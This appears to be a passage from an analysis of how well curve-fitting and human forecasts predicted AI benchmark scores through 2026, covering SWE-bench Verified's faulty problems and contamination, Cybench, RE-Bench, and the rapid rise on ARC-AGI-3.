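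The forecast for RE-Bench was the furthest off. It implied that the best score would rise by 0.12 from 0.61 at the end of 2024, but the score rose by about 0.52, to 1.13. The comparison is a little unfair, because the forecast assumed little work on the scaffold and the score of 1.13 covers only five of the seven problems. Pimpale and colleagues also estimated when models would match the experts. Their best guess was December 2026, about a year too late, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033. That range includes the true date, but it is wide enough to include almost any plausible date.

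### Faults in SWE-bench Verified

The miss on SWE-benchVerified may be due more to faults in the test than to faults in the forecast. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, when the best score was still 80.9%. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that engineers examined 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests require a particular function name that the problem description omits, so correct solutions fail. Others check for features that the description doesn't mention.

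This amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the set. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. Pimpale and colleagues' curve had a ceiling of 100%, which allowed for higher scores, but a score of 87% would have required solving some problems that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible. Epoch AI had earlier doubted that faulty problems were keeping scores near 80%, because it estimated that only 5 to 10% of the problems were faulty. OpenAI's higher count makes it more plausible that they were.

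Contamination has the opposite effect. OpenAI tested one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, and all three could reproduce parts of some problem descriptions or the original programmers' fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning contained information about the parameter from the software's release notes.

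Faulty tests lower the scores and memorized solutions raise them, so nobody knows what the best model would have scored on a sound version of the benchmark. Epoch AI, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", found that scores rose significantly when it upgraded its scaffold and environment in February 2026. Forecasters therefore have to predict changes in how models are tested as well as progress in the models.

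### Human forecasters

At about the same time as Pimpale and colleagues, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast the best scores at the end of 2025. The starting scores below include those of OpenAI's o3, which the organizers added a few weeks after the survey opened.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Pimpale and colleagues | Median person | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
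| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | – | 40% | 40.7% |

The human forecasters and the curves made similar errors on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. Both did far better on Cybench than a forecast of no progress, which would have been 47 points too low. The human forecasters were much more accurate than the curves on RE-Bench, for which Pimpale and colleagues had scores for only eight models.

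A few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts. Epoch AI concluded that some had ignored the existing trend, while others had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. A forecaster who correctly predicts what models can do can therefore still mispredict the best published score by misjudging what companies will disclose.

The respondents weren't typical of the public. AI Digest recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Optimism doesn't seem to explain their accuracy, because respondents who expected this to happen later did about as well. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announces a new round of the survey, which will allow the same comparison with another year of models.

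### Benchmarks that begin near zero

A curve gives little guidance when every model scores near zero, and experts also find such benchmarks difficult. *LiveCodeBench Pro* introduced a collection of competitive programming problems and reported that the best model tested solved none of the hard ones without outside tools.

In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters about these hard problems. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. After the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems, so the 2030 forecast was close to being met years early.

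A reader pointed out that this set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time, and because the forecast was for the best score, many models had a chance to be lucky. Luck may therefore account for part of the gap. But FRI had already found that experts underestimated progress on three older benchmarks, which makes it more likely that experts generally guess too low.

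ARC-AGI-3 shows how fast a score can rise from near zero. It is a set of simple games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. When ARC Prize (2026) launched the benchmark on 25 March, it reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for the best AI system. The April revision of its paper *ARC-AGI-3* raised the best AI score to 0.50%. ARC Prize later reported 30.2% in its post *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and 62.7% in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% with a scaffold that uses OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's context, but 62.7% is the score comparable with the earlier ones.

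The scoring rule probably made the start look flatter than it was. A player's score on a level depends on how many actions it takes compared with a human baseline. Traders on Manifold, a forecasting site, describe the penalty as quadratic, so an agent that completes a level in five times as many actions as the baseline earns only 4% for it. A model can finish some levels and still score close to zero overall.

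By July, an S-curve over time fitted to the scores from March (0.50%) and July (30.2%) would have predicted 66% for early September, close to the actual 62.7%. Starting from 0.26% instead gives 71%. However, the S-curve was chosen with the September result already known, and in March there was only one score to fit, so the curve could have had any slope.

The dated forecasts for ARC-AGI-3 also come from after its launch. In June, the 26 traders in Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* put the chance of a verified score of 50% at 15% before July 2026 and 52% before January 2027. Claude Opus 5 was still well short of 50% in late July, and GPT-6 Astra passed 50% in September. The traders' forecast for the January deadline had a squared error of 0.23, slightly better than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. Without a forecast from March, the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% shows how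 quickly a flat score can change but doesn't count as a failed prediction.

In May, 75 traders in Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* put the chance of a model matching the human baseline this year at 16%. They disagreed about what the baseline meant. It had been the second-best human result on each level until ARC Prize changed it to the median in April. One trader had played a game in fewer actions than the baseline total but scored only 76.6%, because they played a couple of levels slowly. The question is open until the end of December, and the answer could depend on the scaffold, since GPT-6 Astra is 37 points short with one scaffold and 0.1 points short with the other.

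### Errors about pace and errors about one task

A forecaster can be right about general progress and wrong about a particular benchmark, or the reverse. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, forecasts many quantities, so it allows a rough comparison. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), written by the scenario's creators, divides the actual pace of change in each quantity by the predicted pace. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

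The results varied widely between individual quantities. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted. The overall figure is 65% when averaged over categories and 75% when averaged over individual predictions. The second average is higher because almost half of the predictions concern computing power.

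Such judgements can also change quickly. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* discusses forecasts for 2026 that its author, who works at the AI-testing organization METR, made on 14 January. A month later, the software engineering forecasts already seemed much too low to the author.

Misjudging the general pace of progress can't explain all the errors in Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts. They used the same line to predict ratings from dates for every benchmark, so faster progress than expected should have pushed all the scores above the forecasts. Scores on Cybench and RE-Bench were higher than forecast, but the best public results on SWE-bench Verified were lower. The 421 survey respondents also guessed too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench, so the difference isn't an artifact of the curves.

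One plausible explanation is that general progress was faster than expected, but faulty problems held down scores on SWE-bench Verified. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that progress might be faster than they forecast, because most of their data came from before reasoning models. The other plausible explanation is that the forecast of general progress was about right, but gains in hacking and machine-learning research were unusually fast. Chatbot Arena ratings can't easily show which explanation is correct, because they are relative to the other models on the site, and that pool keeps changing.

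A correct forecast of overall progress can still miss a jump on one task. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. Its page *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives that model a score of 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5 thirteen months earlier. That is a rise of about 16 points a year, close to the 15 points a year that Epoch AI had measured up to December 2025. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted the index almost exactly, but it would not have shown that ARC-AGI-3 scores would pass 60% within six months of the benchmark's launch.
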